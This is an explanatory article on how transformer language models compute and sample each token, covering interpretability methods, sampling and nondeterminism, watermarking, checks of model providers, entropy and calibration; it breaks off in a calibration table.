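# Inspecting how a large language model produces each token

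## How a language model produces a token, and what there is to inspect

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every unit of text that could come next, picks one unit, adds it to the end and starts again. These units, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write everything this way, including the reasoning that some of them write before answering.

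Almost all of these models are *transformers*, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer is a neural network, a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations on lists of numbers. The multipliers are the model's *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a person, set their values by adjusting them step by step until the model's predictions fitted a very large body of text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to work out how such networks compute their outputs.

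Anyone with *white-box access*, meaning the permission and the means to read a model's weights and the numbers it computes, can easily save every intermediate result on the way to a token. It is hard to explain why those results came out as they did and why they led to one word rather than another, even when the prompt is only five words long.

### From text to vectors

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) open *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* with a model that continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has", and they ask why it did not choose "have". The verb has to agree with the singular "report", but the nearest noun, "Impressionists", is plural.

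The program first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with an integer, its number in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while a rarer word such as "Impressionists" may be split into two or three. For simplicity, suppose "Impressionists" stays whole and the prompt has five tokens.

Next, the program looks up each integer in the *embedding matrix*, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a *vector*, a list of d numbers, where d is fixed for a given model and is often several thousand. The network also needs information about word order. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the classic method, which adds a second set of numbers to each vector to mark its position. Many current models incorporate position during the attention step instead.

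### What the layers add

Each of the five positions now has its own running list of d numbers, called the *residual stream*. The model is a stack of layers, a few dozen or more, and each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. One run through the whole stack is a *forward pass*, and any number or list of numbers the model computes along the way is an *activation*.

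A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. If h is the residual stream before the layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (Before each block, and once more at the end of the stack, the program rescales the list to a standard size, an operation called *layer normalization*.) Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything that the blocks so far have contributed. Barez and colleagues regard this as central to the study of transformers, because it lets an analyst split a large computation into separate contributions.

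Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another. An attention block contains several *heads* that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the list at each position by three learned matrices to get that position's *query*, *key* and *value*. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products). It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The *softmax* function then turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each of these powers by their total.

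weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream at position i.

Suppose that at the last position of the prompt, one head gives "report" a weight of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 over the remaining tokens. The head then adds mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "report" to the last position. If an earlier layer marked that noun as singular, the copy can carry this information to the position where the model predicts the verb. The code for attention contains no rule about subjects and verbs, so whether any head behaves like this depends entirely on the four matrices.

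The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the list by a learned matrix, usually producing a much longer list, and applies a simple function to every entry, such as setting negative numbers to zero. It then multiplies the result by a second learned matrix to return it to length d. The entries of the longer list are the model's *neurons*. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common view in which the first matrix determines what pattern each neuron detects, and the second determines what the neuron adds to the stream when that pattern appears.

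### From scores to one token

After the last layer, only the list at the final position matters for the next token. The *unembedding matrix*, W_U, holds one list of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the program takes the dot product of the final residual stream with each of them. The results are the *logits*, one raw score per token. A second use of softmax turns the logits into the *next-token distribution*, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole step in one line, where h_L is the stream after the last layer and LN is layer normalization:

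p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W_U LN(h_L))

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "has", "have" and "was", with logits of 4, 2 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them.

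Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues explain that, if the analyst treats the last rescaling as fixed, every attention head and feed-forward block makes its own direct contribution to every token's score. In the invented example, "has" leads "have" by 2 points, and an analyst might find that one head contributed 1.5 of them, a feed-forward block another 1, and everything else together minus 0.5. This decomposition is useful, but it leaves out indirect effects, such as those of an early head that only changed what a later head picked up.

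The forward pass ends with the distribution. Separate code, the *sampling* step, then picks one token, usually by using a random number. If it picks "has", the program appends "has" to the text and runs the network again to get the next token.

The second run takes less computation than the first. A position takes input only from itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values at the first five positions stay the same when a sixth token arrives. The program stores them and computes only what the new position needs. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) divides the process into a *prefill* stage, which handles the prompt, and a *decode* stage, which produces the response token by token. The model's *internal state* consists of the stored keys and values, to which every token adds, and the other activations of the pass. The tokens and the weights determine this state, apart from small rounding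 differences, so the random draw affects it only through the token it picked.

### Written code and learned weights

Programmers wrote part of this process, and training filled in the rest.

| Step | What programmers wrote | What training set |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizing | The rule for cutting text and the lookup of integers | Nothing in the network; the vocabulary is a list that a person can read |
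| Embedding | The lookup of a row | The numbers in each row |
| Attention | The formula, the restriction to earlier positions, the order of operations | The matrices for queries, keys, values and output |
| Feed-forward block | Multiply, apply a simple function, multiply again | Both matrices |
| Unembedding | The multiplication and softmax | W_U |
| Sampling | The whole rule | Nothing |

The code for the sampling step is short and readable. The attention code is also short, and a competent programmer can follow it in an afternoon, but reading it doesn't show why the model prefers "has". Running the same code with different weights may reverse that preference or produce gibberish. The explanation is in the weights and the activations they produce on this prompt, which are all unlabelled numbers.

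### Recorded, readable, explained

A process can be more or less open to inspection, as with a household's electricity use. A smart meter stores a reading every half hour. The consumption is *recorded*, because the numbers are on file and a resident can download them, whether or not anyone knows what they mean. After a while she recognises the oven in the evening peak. That figure is now *readable*, because a person can say what it stands for. Then a bill comes in too high, and she suspects the old freezer in the garage. She works out how much the freezer should add to the bill, unplugs it for a month, and the next bill falls by about that amount. The high bill is now *explained*, because there is an account of how the parts produced it and that account has passed a test.

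Recording a language model's activations takes a few lines of code, but interpreting them is much harder, partly because one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that have no obvious connection, as Barez and colleagues describe. Explaining a behaviour is harder still. Researchers usually try to do so by finding a *circuit*, a set of the network's components and the connections between them. According to Barez and colleagues, disabling the circuit should impair the behaviour, and the circuit should still reproduce the behaviour when everything else is disrupted. A small circuit rarely meets both conditions. They estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

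Different parts of one model can have different grades. Sampling is explained from the outset because people wrote the code for it. A middle layer may be fully recorded but barely readable.

### Presence and use

The step from readable to explained is easy to skip by accident, and the tool that most invites the mistake is the *probe*. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for the Impressionists example, a researcher would run the model on thousands of sentences, save the activations at one layer, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind is linear:

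predicted label = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are what the probe learns, and g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new sentences, information about number is present in that layer.

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. The probe and the model are separate systems, as Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses, so a correlation between an activation and a grammatical property doesn't establish whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. For example, a network could add three numbers and also store the sum of the first two in a spare slot that no later step takes as input. A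 probe on that slot would score 100 percent even though the stored sum has no effect on the output.

Probes can also mislead by learning the task themselves. One check is to see how well the probe does on a control task with arbitrary labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites figures from Voita and Titov in which a probe at one layer reached 97.5 percent accuracy on the real task and 91.9 percent on the control. The difference was much larger when Voita and Titov measured how compactly the labels could be encoded with the probe's help, which took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. That is good evidence that the information is present in an accessible form, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

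Showing that a model uses the information in an activation requires an *intervention*, which alters the activation during a forward pass and lets the rest of the computation run, so that any change in the output comes from the alteration. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes the sum of the first two at some location, then adds the third. Given 1, 2, 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter runs it on 4, 5, 6 and saves the activation at that location, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9, then runs 1, 2, 3 again with the saved activation in place of the original. If the hypothesis is right, the network must output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, the location has no influence on the output in this case, even if a probe can accurately predict the sum of the first two numbers from the activation there.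 Geiger and colleagues accept the hypothesis only if the outputs match its predictions for every pair of inputs.

The same swap works on the verb. Take the part of the activation that a probe associates with number, copy it from a sentence with a singular subject into a run on a sentence with a plural one, and see whether "has" gains on "have". A researcher can also remove the information. If w is the direction in which a linear probe finds it, then

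h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

is the same activation with that direction taken out. In two dimensions, with w along the first axis, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Both tests are harder to interpret than the formulas suggest. Removal can damage more than its target, so Elazar and colleagues, who introduced this kind of test in 2021, also removed an equal number of randomly chosen directions for comparison. It also helps to predict the direction of the change beforehand. Removing "singular" should make "has" less likely relative to "have", while a general decline in the model's writing would prove little. Unchanged behaviour is even weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that it does not establish that the model ignored the removed information, because the model may have used a second copy elsewhere or another route through the network.

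### What happens at which depth

Researchers have also studied whether a model's layers perform different tasks in a regular order. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, but interfering with the first layer made their predictions drastically worse. From this and other measurements, they proposed four stages: the model joins tokens into words and names, builds up features of the text, turns those features into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the distribution over next tokens. They described the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and their evidence as tentative.

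In May 2026 Lombardo and colleagues proposed three phases instead, based on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Over roughly the first 20 percent of the depth, candidates for the next token appear together in the residual stream. Over the next 59 percent, one candidate strengthens relative to the rest, and the last 21 percent puts it into a form that W_U can turn into a high logit. Deeper models mostly have a longer middle phase. The two accounts differ on the early layers, where Lad and colleagues saw little progress towards a prediction. They had applied W_U directly to intermediate activations, and Lombardo and colleagues find that this method detects almost nothing until late in the network. With a trained correction added, the model's eventual first choice already ranks first after one layer about 30 percent of the time. Part of that figure could come from the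 correction itself, a concern that also applies to probes. Lombardo and colleagues ran no interventions, so their phases describe where predictive information is but leave open what causes the prediction.

### Where an inspector can look

The simplest place to start is the end of the loop, where a token is drawn from the next-token distribution. An inspector who has the distribution and the random number can repeat the draw and check which token should have come out. The distribution, produced one step earlier, also shows the probabilities of all the tokens the model did not write. Before that step, an inspector can examine the model's internal state, for example to find out how much of the prompt it still contains.

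An inspector can follow a prediction as it forms from layer to layer by using a *lens*, a method that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of tokens. Activations may also hold intermediate steps of an answer that never appear in the text. When a task has a known correct procedure, such as adding two numbers, the inspector can trace which internal quantities influenced which others and compare the model's procedure with the one taught at school. A more recent approach trains a second language model to describe activations in sentences, which are easy to read but difficult to check.

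The last place to inspect is the text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and where a company shows that reasoning in full, anyone can read it without access to the weights. But a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the written steps match the computation that produced the answer.

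## Replaying the random choice of a token

The same logits, sampler settings and random number should produce the same token. In practice, replaying the choice often fails, mainly because the logits come out slightly different.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

*Temperature*, written T, is a number by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

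where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the leading token, while a temperature above 1 gives the others a better chance. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs simply take the token with the highest logit, a rule called *greedy decoding*.

Two further settings remove unlikely tokens. *Top-k* keeps the k tokens with the highest logits. *Top-p* keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their total probability reaches p. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

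Suppose a prompt ends with "The soup was" and the model has three candidates, "hot", "cold" and "salty", with logits of 4, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. If top-p is 0.9, "hot" and "cold" together exceed it, so "salty" is dropped and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. The program assigns the range from 0 to 0.731 to "hot" and the rest, up to 1, to "cold", then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.80 gives "cold". At temperature 0.5, the range for "hot" extends to 0.881, so the same draw gives "hot".

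The draw uses a formula that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a study of how to check the work of companies that run models for others, describe this method and a second one that most current serving software uses because it is faster on graphics processors (GPUs). In *Gumbel-Max sampling*, the program generates a random number gᵢ for every token from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest value of

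ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

If the random numbers for the soup are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, the totals at temperature 1 are 4.2, 4.5 and 1.4, so "cold" has the highest total and is chosen. At temperature 0.5 the totals are 4.1, 3.75 and 1.2, so "hot" is chosen. Each token's chance of being chosen equals its softmax probability, so adding random numbers this way gives the same probabilities as sampling directly from the softmax, but the same seed can give different tokens under the two methods.

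The order in which a program applies temperature and top-p also matters. With temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.85, applying the temperature first raises the probability of "hot" to 0.879, so the program keeps only that token. A program that filters first also keeps "cold".

The logits, settings, seed and sampling code therefore explain this step completely. An inspector can predict that the code will choose "cold", predict that it will choose "hot" at a different temperature, and run it to confirm both. But this doesn't explain why the logits were 4, 3 and 1.

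### Eighty answers to one question

At temperature 0 the sampler makes no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model with 235 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The company gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

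All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They split at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

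Thinking Machines Lab found that the changing order does not come from the unpredictable sequence in which a GPU's parallel cores finish, though this is a common explanation. The forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

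The order of the additions depends on other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a *batch*, and the batch's size determines how the GPU divides up the additions. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum, but in a small one this would leave some cores idle, so several cores share a sum and combine their parts at the end. A user's logits therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control.

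Such small differences can change a greedy choice only when the two highest logits are almost equal, which would explain why the texts agreed for so long. After one token differs, every later forward pass has a different input, so the texts can become very different.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by rewriting normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, which all involve long sums, so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent after LMSYS added similar code to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a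 seed for each request, so they can repeat runs at temperatures above 0.

Besides batch size, the number and version of GPUs can change the text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, especially in models that write long reasoning, where an early rounding difference can grow over many tokens.

A year later, *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program. It compared complete sets of logits bit by bit while changing the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its use of stored keys and values. It also compared logits computed one token at a time with logits computed from the finished text in a single pass. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's repeatable mode passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, both programs failed some comparisons in every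 category. In one vLLM configuration, the token-by-token and single-pass logits matched in only 5 of 384 pairs. This matters for checking an answer afterwards, because the method that takes the least computation is a single pass over the finished text.

Qin and colleagues built their own serving program, also called Vosti, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than the ordinary modes of both programs. They point out that a mismatch in the bits isn't necessarily a bug, and that a repeatable program can still produce the same wrong result every time.

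### Hidden steps between the model and the text

Serving software may do more than sample from the model's distribution. In *speculative decoding*, which teams at Google and DeepMind introduced in 2022 and 2023, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in one forward pass. This is often two to three times faster than generating tokens one by one with the large model.

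Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and p(x) the target model's. The program accepts a proposed token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If the sampler rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(p(x) − q(x), 0). The replacement is therefore always a token to which the draft model gave a lower probability, q(x), than the target model did, p(x).

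In the soup example, the target probabilities are 0.731 for "hot" and 0.269 for "cold". Suppose the draft model gives each 0.5. When it proposes "hot", the program always accepts. When it proposes "cold", the program accepts with probability 0.269 / 0.5 = 0.538, so "cold" comes out 0.5 × 0.538 = 0.269 of the time. The program rejects "cold" the other 0.5 − 0.269 = 0.231 of the time and outputs "hot" instead, so "hot" comes out 0.5 + 0.231 = 0.731 of the time.

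The same argument works for any two distributions. Token x is proposed and accepted with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The replacement step adds max(p(x) − q(x), 0), because the total probability of a rejection equals the sum of these shortfalls over all tokens. The two parts add up to p(x).

Using a draft model leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the same seed may produce different text because the program also uses random numbers to accept or reject the draft's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the server record whether each token was accepted from the draft, replaced a rejected token, or was the extra token that the target model adds when it accepts the whole draft. An auditor with both models could then replay the process, though the researchers did not test this.

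A server can also force an output format, such as a valid data file, by assigning a logit of minus infinity to every token that would break the format. If the format ruled out "hot", the probability of "cold" would rise to 0.881 at temperature 1. A reader who sees only "cold" can't tell that the model originally gave another word a higher probability.

*Watermarking* changes the random choice of tokens so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the text. Google's SynthID-Text, released in 2024, is the best-known example. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) explains that SynthID-Text combines the preceding text with the key to produce a seed, draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round, functions that depend on the seed score the candidates, and those with higher scores advance.

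A tournament with one round, two candidates and scores of 0 or 1 shows the effect. Suppose the key gives "cold" a 1 and "hot" a 0. "Cold" then wins unless both candidates are "hot", so its probability rises from 0.269 to 1 − 0.731² = 0.466. If the key gives the opposite scores, "cold" wins only when both candidates are "cold", with probability 0.269² = 0.072. These two probabilities average to 0.269, the original probability. If both tokens get the same score, the program picks at random between the candidates and the probabilities stay the same. The text looks ordinary to anyone without the key, which is needed to recompute the scores and check whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

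The watermark is weak where the model has little choice, because the key rarely affects the outcome if both candidates are nearly always the same token. Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) reported at the launch that factual answers with few possible wordings were harder to detect, as was text that someone had thoroughly rewritten or translated. *TextSeal* (2026), which compares SynthID-Text with a newer watermark, found that one of its detectors became much less accurate on kinds of text it had not trained on. Such errors could lead to false accusations of using AI.

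Google has watermarked text from its Gemini app since 2024. According to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026), Anthropic began marking text from Claude in August 2026, in line with European rules, and OpenAI promised to extend its own marking to text. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, in *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*, reported that OpenAI would mark ChatGPT answers only for users in the EU, and that Google had opened its SynthID Detector to everyone for images, video and audio.

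### Checking a provider from outside

Many companies sell access to models they run on their own servers, and customers usually have to trust that they get the model they paid for. A provider could save money by *quantizing* the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by sending some requests to a cheaper one. Providers also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

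The Token-DiFR method repeats the sampling step. The auditor needs the weights, the settings, the sampling code and the seed. She runs the prompt and the finished answer through her own copy of the model in a single pass and regenerates the random numbers from the seed. She then works out which token she would have picked at each position. If her token matches the provider's, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the margin by which her token beat the provider's. In the Gumbel-Max example, "cold" beat "hot" 4.5 to 4.2, so a provider that returned "hot" would score 0.3.

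Rounding causes occasional mismatches even when the provider is honest, though more than 98 percent of tokens agree. The auditor therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from runs she knows are correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested. The numbers measure how well the scores separate correct batches from faulty ones when the test may flag at most 1 percent of correct batches. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

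| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Stored keys and values cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The test detected heavy quantization within a few hundred tokens but missed the small change in temperature even after 10,000. When the auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, the test detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

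The seed makes cheating harder. A simpler test checks only how probable the provider's tokens are on average, so a dishonest provider can pass it by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until the average looks right. In experiments, the simpler test did little better than guessing against this trick, while Token-DiFR still worked.

Few providers let customers control the seed and see the sampling code, but neither is necessary at temperature 0. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's and SiliconFlow's scores were consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores, meaning their output differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably accounts for much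 of their difference, so a high score doesn't prove that a provider degraded the model. A low score doesn't prove that a provider always runs the correct model either, because it could do so only for requests at temperature 0.

TokenRhythm Technologies developed a test, described in *API-TAIL* (2026), that needs no seed and works at ordinary temperatures. The auditor uses her own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is compared with what that model would typically write. She fits one temperature to the whole batch, to allow for settings that the provider hasn't disclosed, and then counts the answers that are still far too surprising. For each of 26 apparently honest services, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 percent of simulated audits. When a provider replaced 10 percent of 200 answers with those of another model, the test detected it at least 69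 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings.

It failed completely in one of the others. With answers of normal length, it detected the older model Qwen3.6-27B being served as Qwen3.8-27B in 69 percent of audits when its answers came from an outside provider. When they came from the developer's own platform, it detected the substitution in none of the audits, even with 400 requests. A replacement that writes enough like the advertised model can go undetected.

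Both tests require the weights of the advertised model, so customers can't run either test on closed models such as Claude. Cryptography could in principle prove that a provider ran a particular computation without revealing the weights, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by checking only a small, selected share of requests, and report that this lowers a server's throughput by less than 1 percent.

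The provider can also send compressed activations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization from just two tokens this way. But the activations prove only that the model processed the text, so a provider could produce an answer by other means, run it through the correct model and send activations that pass the check. Token-DiFR checks how the provider chose the tokens, but it needs thousands of them to detect subtle faults. For these faults, it verifies a batch of answers as a whole and may miss a problem in one of them.

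All these checks compare a provider's output with what the advertised model would produce, so they don't detect the model's own mistakes. If the model gave the wrong birthplace for Feynman, an honest provider would return the same error and pass.

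## What next-token probabilities disclose

If a model gives the wrong birthplace for Feynman, its next-token distribution shows whether the right one was a close second. Software usually returns the distribution as logarithms of the probabilities, or *logprobs*. A logprob is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so a full list of logprobs contains nearly as much information as the logits.

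### Entropy

The *entropy* of a distribution measures how widely it spreads its probability over the tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In the soup example at temperature 1, "hot", "cold" and "salty" had probabilities of 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. Their terms in the entropy sum are 0.246, 0.350 and 0.117, which add up to about 0.71. The entropy would be 0 if one token had probability 1, and 0.69 if two tokens each had probability 0.5, so the next token was about as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

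The next token is far more certain than that at most positions in a text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities for more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about competition mathematics. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half the positions and above 0.672 at only 20 percent. On average, it was lowest for word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, and highest for words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose".

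Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because they thought the reasoning could branch there. To check, they changed the temperature at those positions separately from the rest. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the text into nonsense. Randomness at these positions therefore matters on average, but the experiment doesn't show whether any particular token, such as a "however", decided an answer.

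### Tokens that change the answer

To find out where a different token would have led, a researcher can insert it and let the model carry on. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had the model write an answer, then went through it token by token. At each position they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent, put each in turn at that position and had the model finish the text 30 times. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. The chance of each final answer at position t is then

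oₜ = Σ_w p(w | text before t) · oₜ,w

where oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after token w. Suppose a model is working out who the British head of state is, and gives "2021" a probability of 0.6 and "2024" one of 0.4 as the current year. If the first always leads to Queen Elizabeth and the second always to King Charles, the chances are 60 to 40 before the draw. Once "2021" is in the text, they are 100 to 0.

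A statistical test then checked these probabilities for sudden changes. It found at least one change in 63 percent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and in 27 percent on the school mathematics set GSM8k. It found none on a simple coin-flip task.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. A confidence estimate from the first token of this answer would be about 40 percent, but one from the last token would be almost 100 percent because the text contained the mistake by then.

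In a physics answer, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct result, but then gave the result as 9.8. It had assigned "9" a probability of 54 percent and "8" a probability of 29 percent. Some other points where the choice of token changed the answer were harder to predict. In one mathematics problem, an opening bracket before an unnecessary remark made the wrong answer $3,528 the most likely, while a different token there would have favoured $504, which was also wrong.

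The method uses about a million tokens for each answer examined, which cost $2 at the time. Bigelow and colleagues therefore tested only 30 questions per task, on one model that is now old.

Entropy takes much less compute than resampling, so many researchers use it to guess where the choice of token will change the reasoning, but it is an unreliable guide. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found by resampling that the reasoning can continue in the same way after a high-entropy position, such as one where the probability is split between "company" and "company's". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used to plan the next stage of a solution have high entropy, but that fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. *ARES* (2025) reports that high-entropy tokens are often mostly punctuation and function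 words, and it got better results by averaging entropy over several neighbouring tokens.

Forks may also differ from the connectives that Wang and colleagues found. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the most common forks on competition mathematics were brackets, variables, operators and digits, and 83 percent came in the middle of a key step or right after it. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviewed this research in July and found no agreement on whether high entropy marks a real fork or the model's uncertainty.

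Part of the disagreement may come from adding unlike things together. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the choice of whether to write a connective, the choice of which connective, and the choice of content. If s is the total probability of connectives and formatting tokens, then

H = H(connective or content) + s · H(which connective) + (1 − s) · H(which content)

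Suppose a model gives "so" and "therefore" 25 percent each and the number "12" the other 50 percent. The choice between a word and a number contributes 0.69 nats of entropy, and the choice between the two words contributes 0.5 × 0.69, for a total of 1.04, although "12" is the only possible number. At another position, the model gives "12" and "7" 50 percent each. The entropy there is only 0.69 nats, but the answer depends on which token is sampled.

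Papamichalis and Ruane examined the fifth of positions with the highest entropy in models with extra training on mathematics or on another model's reasoning. They attribute 26 to 41 percent of those positions to connectives and formatting. An analyst can't ignore these positions, because in one such model the choice of connective was strongly related to the first content token after it.

### Probability and confidence

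A probability of 0.9 for an answer is a useful measure of confidence only if such answers are right about 90 percent of the time. A model for which this holds at every level of probability is *calibrated*. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts N answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

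ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95 percent and gets 48 (80 percent) right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 65 percent and gets 26 (65 percent) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

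Models tend to be well calibrated after their initial training on large amounts of text and much less so after *post-training*, which turns them into assistants. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They read the probabilities of A, B, C and D from the logits. They also tested the assistant versions with and without the *chat template*, the fixed format that marks who is speaking.

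| Model | Base: error in points | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat template | Accuracy, base to assistant with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8% to 69.1% |
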